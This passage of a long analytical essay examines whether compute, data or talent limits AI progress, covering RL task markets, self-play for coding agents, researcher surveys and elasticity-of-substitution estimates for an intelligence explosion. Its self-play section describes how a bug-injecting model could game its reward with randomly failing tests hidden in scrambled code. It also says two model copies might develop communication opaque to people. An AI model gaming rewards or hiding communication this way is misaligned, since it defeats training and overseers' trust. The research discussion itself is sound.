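The cost of long reasoning is falling. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models. People who need the newest abilities also benefit less from falling prices than those who want last year's, because they still pay the high initial price.

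### The forecast and the models of 2026

Cursor provides the most direct test of what happens once RL uses more compute than pretraining. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model, until post-training used more compute than pretraining had. It also reports that coding ability kept improving, most of all on hard tasks.

This counts against any reading of Ord on which gains stop at that point. It is weaker evidence about how much compute further gains require, because Cursor measured the gains on its own internal test and did not publish the rate at which scores rose with compute. Composer 1.5 also writes out its reasoning, which Cursor calls critical to the model's intelligence, much as Ord would expect. Cursor is training a significantly larger successor from scratch with ten times the total compute, so it evidently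 thinks something besides more RL on the old model is worth paying for.

The largest developers have published too little to show whether the pattern holds. Models have improved much since GPT-5, so progress did not stop after one or two more steps in RL. But OpenAI has not said how much of the improvement came from RL, a better pretrained model or longer reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 was expensive, which fits Ord's prediction that high performance would depend on heavy spending on inference.

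### The supply of tasks

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, collected information from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. They distinguish the environment, which is the software a model acts in, from the task, which is an instruction and a grader. For example, a copy of a spreadsheet program is an environment that might support hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region. In coding, each environment often has just one task.

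A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score, because common RL methods work by comparing attempts. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 16 attempts have a 28% chance of including a success and 64 attempts have a 73% chance. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds on about 70% of attempts. Tasks therefore become too easy as models improve, and laboratories have to keep replacing them with harder ones. Cursor describes this happening during the training of Composer 2.5, when the model began to get most of its problems right.

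Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. The environments cost extra. SemiAnalysis, an analyst newsletter, reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A buyer who wants sole use of an environment or task pays four to five times as much.

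Total spending on environments and tasks is large but well below spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual prices, and ignoring the cost of the environments themselves, that would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks. For comparison, they give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026, though the two companies differ in size.

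Good tasks can be scarce even if they take up a small share of the budget. If money alone could produce them, laboratories would presumably buy more whenever compute was going to waste. The interviewees described problems with quality control. One founder of an environment company called maintaining quality while scaling up "the number one bottleneck" and said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher at a smaller laboratory said it was hard to find people to oversee the contractors and make sure they were not just using language models. Another interviewee complained about how many buggy website copies were on sale. These accounts suggest that much of the data shortage comes from a shortage of people who can design tasks, anticipate cheating and check quality.

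Some of these people have an interest in saying so, since companies that sell tasks benefit if laboratories believe that good ones are scarce. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that laboratories will soon prefer a few expensive, carefully made tasks to many cheap ones. It supports this with its own estimate, which Barber and Denain repeat, that laboratories spend about $2,400 of compute on each task. If the estimate is right, the reasoning is sound, because a poor task wastes more money on compute than it saves on the purchase.

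Buyers' behaviour is better evidence. One founder says laboratories are building more tasks themselves. Cursor has automated some of this work, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2 and using earlier versions of its model to set up and check new environments. Such efforts to get around a shortage are one sign of a binding constraint, but they also suggest that it can be loosened. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, so heavy reliance on synthetic tasks did not prevent a strong result.

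### Self-play for software

In Go, self-play let programs generate as much experience as their compute allowed. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to do the same for programming. One language model with 32 billion parameters plays two roles. As the injector, it receives a real program, works out how to run the tests, introduces a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. As the solver, it sees the broken program and what was taken out of the tests, and has to make the original tests pass. A failed repair can become the starting point for a new bug.

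Automatic checks reject faulty tasks. They confirm, for example, that the tests passed before the change and failed after it, and that every altered file contributes to the bug. The solver earns +1 for a full repair and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails
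- 1 − 1.8s in all other cases

With eight attempts per bug, the injector earns a reward of 0.775 for a bug solved once and 0.1 for a bug solved four times. It should therefore make bugs hard, but not so hard that all eight attempts are likely to fail. It does best when the success rate is about 20%.

After 150 updates, the model's score had risen by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. These gains are well above the usual noise of about two points. The model stayed ahead of one trained on the same programs with tasks and tests written or selected by people. The gains carried over to issues described in ordinary language, although the self-play had never used such descriptions.

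The experiment still required human work, since people had written the real programs it used and had already installed the software they depended on. Simply asking the model to insert bugs produced trivial one-line changes, and telling it to delete large pieces of code or undo past improvements worked better. The feedback about difficulty mattered very little, since an injector rewarded only for passing the checks did almost as well. Generating new bugs throughout training helped more than reusing bugs from earlier runs. A standard run used 512 GPUs, 448 to generate attempts and 64 to update the model, so this method replaces people's work with a good deal of compute.

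Wei and colleagues doubt that much longer self-play would keep working. In Go, one player can win only by playing better than the other, so each has to keep learning. A task-setter has easier ways to earn its reward. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does. If the rules forbid random tests, it could hide the random failure in the program and scramble the code so the solver can't find it. The task-setter would then get the maximum reward on every task, and the solver would learn nothing.

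The injector could also settle on one narrow kind of problem without cheating. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the injector can keep adding digits until the success rate is right, and never set any other kind of problem. The solver would improve a little at multiplication and then stop improving. The paper presents these strategies as theoretical and does not report that its model found them in 150 updates, but stronger models and longer training would make them easier to find.

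The team's suggested remedies all limit the self-play. They advise basing tasks on a large and varied collection of real programs and keeping the injector close to its original instructions. Compute can then produce many tasks from each program, but the variety has to come from outside the self-play, a limit that Go never had. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's ordinary language without fresh human examples, since two copies of a model may develop ways of communicating that work for them but that people can't understand.

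## What researchers argue and report about compute, data and talent

Researchers who know these systems well disagree about what limits AI progress, sometimes while citing the same projects. Most give reasons that we can check against those projects. Surveys and interviews show who holds each view. This matters because a researcher with four GPUs faces different shortages from one with thousands.

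### The case for compute

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the RL pioneer Rich Sutton made the best-known argument for compute. He wrote that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use computation have proved most effective "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argued that researchers tend to plan as if their computers will never improve, so their main way to do better is to build in human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but such systems stop improving. In slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available to methods that can use it, mainly search and learning.

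Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, programs using search and self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed methods based on hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

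These examples support a claim about which methods work best in the long run, but compute may not have been the scarcest input, because someone also had to find a method that could use it. Sutton acknowledges this for speech recognition, where success came once computation was available and "a means was found to put it to good use". He also picked four successes and does not discuss general methods that failed despite more compute, so his examples cannot show how often relying on more compute succeeds. Since the argument depends on falling compute prices, it can justify waiting as well as spending. An amount of training compute that only the largest projects used in 2017 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars by late 2023.

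The game projects fit Sutton's pattern only partly. AlphaZero fits it well, and in Generals.io the advantage of hand-designed rewards shrank as training went on. But in DeepMind's tests, AlphaStar needed human games to become even moderately good. Sutton could reply that more compute would eventually have made the human games unnecessary. No single project can refute his claim, because he doesn't say how soon this should happen.

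OpenAI had provided an example nine months before the essay. When OpenAI Five first beat amateur teams, OpenAI wrote that the system had done so "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". It had not expected an existing algorithm to plan so far ahead. In the paper that introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, the weight agents gave a reward halved with every half-second of delay. OpenAI Five used the same algorithm, but the weight halved every five minutes, an interval 600 times as long. After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OpenAI repeated that the fundamental improvement it had needed was scale.

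### The work people still did

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that learning from more data moves human ingenuity elsewhere instead of removing the need for it. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. Learning to do this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network, design the training and label the data, and Brooks wanted any comparison of methods to count this human work as well as the computation.

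OpenAI's account of its Dota project largely supports him. In March 2017 an early agent beat other programs but got confused against people. The team then randomized the units' health, speed and starting level during training so that the agent had to cope with unfamiliar situations, and it began to beat people. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, the team added more randomization and the player began to lose. For OpenAI Five, the team also assigned heroes to random parts of the map early in each training game and penalized them for leaving. Training also improved when the team fixed bugs, including one that gave the agent a large penalty for reaching level 25.

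Compute sometimes replaced this kind of work. The team had used a special reward to teach its one-against-one agent to block its own troops, a standard trick for slowing their advance. Later, a two-against-two agent left training while a team member was on holiday learned the trick without that reward. OpenAI's claim is therefore right about the learning algorithm, but "scale" leaves out a good deal of skilled work on what the agent experienced.

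Newer hardware has weakened another of Brooks's arguments. He cited reports that the time for a chip's computing power to double was lengthening from one year to twenty, but Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has eight times the rated speed of the TPUs that trained AlphaStar in 2019. The market for RL tasks supports his point about human work, since laboratories now pay people to design the problems and graders that language models learn from.

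Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, now counts Sutton among those who doubt that scaling them is enough. That doubt is largely consistent with Sutton's essay. Language models start by learning from what people have written, and in the essay he warned against filling agents with human discoveries and asked for agents that "can discover like we can".

### A critic who changed his mind

Alex Irpan, who worked on RL at Google, wrote the period's most detailed criticism of it, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He pointed out that one of the best Atari agents needed about 83 hours of play per game to reach human level on the median game. Other methods often did better with less effort. For example, a planning method from 2012 controlled simulated robots well without training, because it could run the simulator before each move.

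RL was also unreliable. Irpan trained ten agents to balance a pendulum, a very simple task, with identical settings and different random starting points, and three failed. He had expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks, but bugs made it take six. When a run fails, researchers can't easily tell whether the cause is the idea, the code or bad luck. They therefore have to repeat each experiment several times for every setting they try, which quickly increases the compute they need. A more reliable algorithm would need fewer repeats, so part of the apparent shortage of compute comes from weaknesses in the methods.

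Irpan listed conditions that make RL easier: almost unlimited experience, a simplified task, self-play, a clear reward that the agent can't cheat, and quick feedback. OpenAI Five had all of these to some degree. Its success did not surprise him much, though he had expected such long games to need more than Proximal Policy Optimization. He had previously credited hardware and software equally for AI progress, but in June 2018 he moved to 60–40 in favour of hardware, because standard algorithms kept working once people ran them at the right scale (Irpan, 2018). Irpan (2024) reports that he had reached 65% for compute by 2020 and about 80% by 2024, after the success of large language models.

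Two years after Irpan's critique, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that "huge algorithmic advances" had dealt with most of the problems it raised. EfficientZero supports this claim on sample efficiency, since it reached human level on Atari with two hours of play.

Irpan's percentages are a useful record of how one well-informed person's view changed, but not a measurement. He calls the split a "horrid simplification", because new ideas make hardware more useful and more hardware lets people try more ideas. Since each multiplies the other's effect, neither has a fixed share of the result. One of his own examples shows the difficulty, because it is at least as good an argument for ideas as for compute. Training a language model on examples of people's instructions let it outperform an untuned model more than a hundred times larger, which he says made ChatGPT possible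 with the compute of the time.

By 2024 Irpan thought data was a harder problem than hardware, because self-play had supplied data only in game-like settings. He expected models to become good enough to generate their own training data, though he was unsure when. If they did, people would mostly check the data and help models get started on new tasks.

### From scaling back to research

One way to tell whether an input is scarce is to ask what someone would do with much more of it. Willison (2024) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who says that around 2011 he would hardly have known how to use a computer ten times bigger. The field lacked better algorithms. GPT-3 changed this in 2020 by showing that a larger model would improve at a wide range of practical tasks, and by 2024 he knew exactly what he would do with the bigger computer. He added that this might not last.

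Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), expects AI to return to an age of research, "just with big computers". In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling as a low-risk investment, because more data and compute reliably produced a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He also says there are now more companies than ideas.

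Sutskever argues that important ideas have needed little compute to test. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. He thinks better ideas are necessary because models generalize much worse than people. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and beats one who practises for 100, but learns less that is useful elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since solved unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer actions than the median person, which weakens his argument about generalization for at least one kind of task.

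The GPU counts are in line with OpenAI's list of important results that used little compute, but they cover only the published experiments, not the earlier failures. They also come from ideas that worked at small scale. Ideas that work only at large scale would never appear on such a list, because nobody could have discovered them with little compute. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave a possible example, training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Khatri and colleagues likewise found that some RL methods for language models looked better in short runs but did worse in long ones.

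Patel also objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and he asked how SSI would recognize the next transformer among fifty ideas. Sutskever answered that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever has an interest in his argument because his company has less compute than its rivals and depends on better ideas.

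He still thinks compute matters. He agrees that building the best system takes much more of it than testing an idea, and that it decides who leads when every company uses the same approach. He later clarified that scaling will keep improving models but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He and Karpathy therefore disagree mostly about whether the next large gains will come from improving the current kind of model or replacing it.

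### What researchers told CSET

In 2022 CSET, which had just forecast that costs would end the growth in training compute, surveyed researchers about their own work. The team collected 27,172 email addresses of U.S.-based authors who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, *Resource Democratization*, 2024). Because most of these people were academics, the team added 3,894 industry researchers and engineers from LinkedIn.

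The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, a response rate of about 1.7% if the team wrote to everyone on both lists. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government. Respondents could choose more than one field of work; 80 chose RL, 151 computer vision and 143 language processing.

The team asked each person about the project that had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. Ninety percent of respondents said specialized knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Respondents also said what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Fifty-two percent chose researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth chose compute, and a similar share chose collecting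 or cleaning data.

Researchers had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute, about as often as for a lack of researchers, but 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

Respondents gave compute a larger role when asked about AI as a whole. The table shows the share who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress or would drive it in the future.

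| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Having more researchers came last for the next decade, behind compute, although talent had come first for respondents' own projects. Respondents may have thought the field needs better ideas more than it needs additional people.

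### Interpreting the answers

The survey's most quoted comparison, 90% for skill against 52% for compute, is weak evidence of which input was scarce. Every project needs someone who knows how to do it, so nearly everyone will call skill important, even on a team where another researcher would add nothing. The wording also set a higher bar for compute, because respondents rated the importance of "large amounts" of compute but not of large amounts of talent.

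The question about a doubled budget is better because respondents say what they would do with more money. But their answers depend on what they already have and what their budgets usually pay for. Among academics, 82% used computers that their institution owned and that were already paid for. The "talent" category also combined two possible answers, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers.

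People may also have adapted to the compute they had. In *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Rebecca Gelles and Veronica Kinoshita, who co-wrote the survey, told AIhub that academics with little compute had settled into fields and projects that did not need much, but that more compute could still help newcomers and make other problems solvable. One respondent wrote of deliberately choosing projects that a lack of compute would not block. Someone who chooses projects this way reports no shortage, even though a shortage has determined what they study.

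Heavy users' answers support this explanation. The more GPU-hours people had used on their most demanding project, the more they worried about having enough compute to contribute in future, and academics with very high use worried most. Overall, academics and people in industry reported similar GPU-hours and similar levels of concern, but academics spent less money and were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. An hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one, so equal hours do not mean equal computing power.

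The survey offers little direct evidence about RL. Gelles and colleagues put their comparisons between fields in an online appendix, and the paper gives no separate results for the 80 people in RL. Even in a random sample, 80 answers would leave a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points. CSET has published its questions and code but not the individual answers, so outsiders cannot reanalyse this group. Adding 47 responses that the team gathered through professional networks did not change the core results, but the survey could still be biased by who chose to reply.

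The survey therefore describes a self-selected group of mostly academic U.S. researchers a few months before ChatGPT appeared. CSET concluded that providing more compute is not an all-purpose way to promote AI progress and could even widen existing inequalities, since heavy users would be the most eager to take it. That is reasonable advice for a government trying to help the typical researcher. Gelles and colleagues also write that compute limited progress towards more general models, but only for a small minority of researchers. That minority included the people building the systems behind the most prominent claims about AI progress.

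### Universities and leading laboratories since then

Later evidence from universities more strongly suggests that compute limits research. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. It also reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while Epoch AI identified none from academia. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a U.S. National Science Foundation workshop report, concludes that limited access restricts the topics most researchers can study.

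This is compatible with CSET's finding, because people who have changed topics no longer run into the limit every day. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) makes a similar distinction, citing CSET's result alongside several studies that found unequal access to compute limited academics' contributions to frontier research in particular.

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at major AI companies. It asked them to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Such a company would have 900 times as much mental labour but only its usual growth in compute. The researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit.

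The imagined scenario makes labour abundant, so compute was bound to look scarce. However, one interviewee said compute was already holding experiments back, with a backlog waiting to run. The answers varied with the kind of work. Coding time tends to limit small experiments, and one researcher thought talent limited fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, more than compute did. Forethought also reports that RL experiments tend to have more bugs than most, so they would gain more from extra skilled labour. It found the five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress.

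Researchers who name compute as the main bottleneck do not necessarily expect slow progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and even the lowest guess was a doubling of the speed of progress. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories.

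Compute and talent are both expensive for the leading companies. Several laboratories told Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, that they feared they had bought too little compute, partly because customer demand had grown faster than they expected. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls having a tenth of a competitor's compute a huge handicap, partly because it makes experiments harder to run. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of researchers who command extraordinary pay and keep moving between companies. Their offers include vast computing resources as well as money, so employers evidently believe that even the most sought-after researchers want more compute.

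## Economic estimates of how far researchers can replace compute

Laboratories spend heavily on both researchers and compute, so they evidently want more of each, but their spending doesn't show what would happen if one became plentiful while the other stayed fixed. Economists have a standard formula for estimating this and have recently applied it to AI research, mainly because AI systems may soon do much of the researchers' work. Progress could then accelerate sharply if research can go much faster on the same chips, but otherwise the supply of compute will still limit how fast it goes.

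### A formula with two inputs

The formula gives the pace of research (Y) from research compute (K) and research labour (L). Research compute includes experiments but not training the final model.

Y = (αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, and ρ is therefore negative, they are complements, and a fixed supply of either limits output however much the other grows.

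Tom Davidson worked through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Set α to 0.5, ρ to −0.2 and both inputs to 1, so that Y is also 1. Now keep compute fixed and add labour:

- With 100 times the labour, L<sup>ρ</sup> is 100<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 0.40. The bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70, and 0.70<sup>−5</sup> is about 6. Research goes six times faster.
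- With unlimited labour, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks to zero and only compute's 0.5 remains in the bracket. Since 0.5<sup>−5</sup> is 32, research can never go more than 32 times faster.

When ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is only 0.5<sup>−2.5</sup>, or about 5.7. The table compares these two values of ρ with ρ = 0, where the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1−α</sup>.

| Labour, with compute fixed | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
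|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 times faster | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The choice of ρ makes little difference when labour grows tenfold but an enormous difference when it grows a thousandfold. Data on ordinary staff growth are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a sudden, very large increase in the number of AI researchers.

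### Opposite answers from the same records

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way four companies changed their mix of inputs as prices changed. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the years they list add up to 25.

If companies choose the cheapest mix that gets the research done, the formula leads to

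ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the cost of a researcher and r the price of compute. The estimate of σ is then the slope of a line. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over these years, and compute per employee rose even faster than the relative price fell. The slope came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. A test of an idea meant for GPT-4 presumably needs more compute than one meant for GPT-2, so Whitfill and Wu defined the number of useful experiments as

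E = x × K/T

where T is training compute and x is a bonus for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. With E in place of K in the production function, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

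Whether compute seems able to replace researchers can depend on whether the input is measured as raw compute or as experiments. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves while training runs grow tenfold, so that a full-size experiment costs five times as much as before. Over the same period, a laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If the input is raw compute, its share of spending rose as its price fell, as we would expect if compute could replace researchers. If the input is experiments, the share rose along with the price, as we would expect if the laboratory couldn't do without them.

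The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. K/T is therefore always one third in their data, and the number of full-size experiments never changes. The second estimate then depends entirely on how staff numbers changed with prices after controlling for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

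The other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Pay figures come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The rest come mostly from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using.

They repeated the analysis in several ways. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it. The first was less stable:

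- Using only the years from 2020 on, it fell to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1.
- With a different calculation of compute prices, it fell to 0.89.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 makes researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes. That may matter less than it seems, because σ = 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, and with α at 0.5 the ceiling would be more than 300. Both later worked on Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 paper, which cites their August 2025 paper for the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back.

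### Epoch AI's case and Davidson's reply

How well researchers can replace compute matters most for what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, the algorithms make the systems better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. Epoch AI argued that limited compute would probably end this acceleration early. It knew of no good estimate of how well labour can replace compute in AI research, so it looked at other industries. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4 and a ceiling of just under six. Ideas also get harder to find, so once extra labour stopped helping, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

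The comparison with factories is the weaker part of this case. The best point in the case is that even good AI researchers can't reliably tell which ideas will work until they test them, sometimes in long runs, as Khatri and colleagues found with RL for language models.

Davidson gave several reasons to expect labour to go further in AI research than in a factory:

- The published estimates, which he understands to run from about −1.2 to −0.15, often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands.
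- Most of those estimates cover short periods. Over longer ones, businesses reorganize to use whatever is plentiful, and ρ comes out closer to zero. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days.
- The estimates measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best, and the median guess was six times.
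- Unlimited skilled labour could design better experiments, stop the failures early and make every part of the system more efficient. Davidson finds it implausible that all this would speed up progress less than tenfold.

Another reason to doubt the formula is that it is symmetric, so it also limits the gains from adding compute. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, unlimited compute could never make a team of researchers more than 5.7 times as productive. That is hard to believe of researchers in 2012, when AlexNet was trained on two GPUs. The formula may work well enough for small changes to the current mix of inputs and still be badly wrong for large ones.

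Davidson's most important argument is that compute matters to research only because experiments use it, and that better algorithms let each experiment use less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same point about past progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could therefore run many more experiments at GPT-2's level.

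A sceptic can answer that researchers don't need more experiments on small models like GPT-2. If the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, better algorithms don't make more of them possible, because the largest runs also use those algorithms and become correspondingly more capable. Whitfill and Wu's second version uses this reasoning.

Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

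This is his best point, because it comes from AI's history. It is strong evidence against a σ near zero. Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio, so their data could not have shown the decline. But the number of researchers and the compute available for smaller experiments both grew during those ten years. The record therefore shows that progress can continue with fewer full-size experiments, but not that it can accelerate on a fixed supply of compute.

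How much researchers can learn from small experiments seems to depend on what they want to know. Zheng and colleagues' scaling laws for games usefully predicted runs a hundred times larger. They offer the kind of saving x represents, but only for agents trained by a known method. Choosing between new methods, which is a large part of research, is harder.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He expects compute to make little difference early in an intelligence explosion and possibly a large difference later. In the table, however, ρ = −0.2 already cuts the speed to a third of the Cobb-Douglas value when labour has grown a thousandfold. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He isn't sure that Epoch AI would disagree with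 that range.

### What laboratories spend on compute and staff

Companies publish little about how they divide research spending. The best available figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill guess that leading laboratories spend 59–75% of their research money on compute and the rest on researchers. They also estimate from OpenAI's records after late 2022 that its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold.

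One projection puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute at about $19 billion in 2026. Applying these shares to that figure gives a rough estimate of $6 billion to $13 billion for research staff, though the true figure may be lower if compute's share has kept growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, which may lead to better figures. To estimate substitution, economists would also need the matching figures for research pay.

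The split matters because compute's share of spending equals its weight α in the formula, provided the laboratory minimizes its costs and α is measured at today's mix of inputs. Davidson assumed that α was a half. If it is two thirds, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4. A ceiling above 30 would then require ρ to be higher than about −0.12.

This method also assumes that a laboratory gains as much from an extra dollar spent on chips as from one spent on people, since otherwise it would shift its budget. The estimates therefore can't show which input is the binding constraint today. They address what would happen if labour suddenly became abundant. The assumption fails if a laboratory can't get the chips it wants at the market price, as several companies now fear.

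Ho and Whitfill used the shares to ask whether an intelligence explosion could sustain itself. They define the returns to research, r, so that doubling research inputs multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2<sup>r</sup>. If AI systems supply the inputs, progress accelerates only when r is above 1. Their estimate divides the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of inputs, weighted by their shares of spending:

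r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The growth rates are continuous annual rates, so a rate of 1.1 is roughly a threefold improvement a year. If labour grows and compute doesn't, only labour's third of the inputs increases, and under Cobb-Douglas r falls to about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1. Another method, which measured research effort by the number of published papers, gave central estimates above 1 for computer vision, RL and language models, with very wide margins of error. Dividing these estimates by three also puts them below 1.

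This is a serious problem for Davidson's view, because he thinks the returns are easily high enough at ρ = 0. But the paper counts leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, and the laboratory figures leave out the work of academics. If this omitted research grew more slowly, as Ho and Whitfill suspect, the true returns are higher. The calculation also treats progress as a growing number of equally capable researchers, although AI systems also become more capable. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the algorithms.

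### When AI systems supply the labour

People and compute are separate inputs as long as people do the research. An AI researcher needs chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

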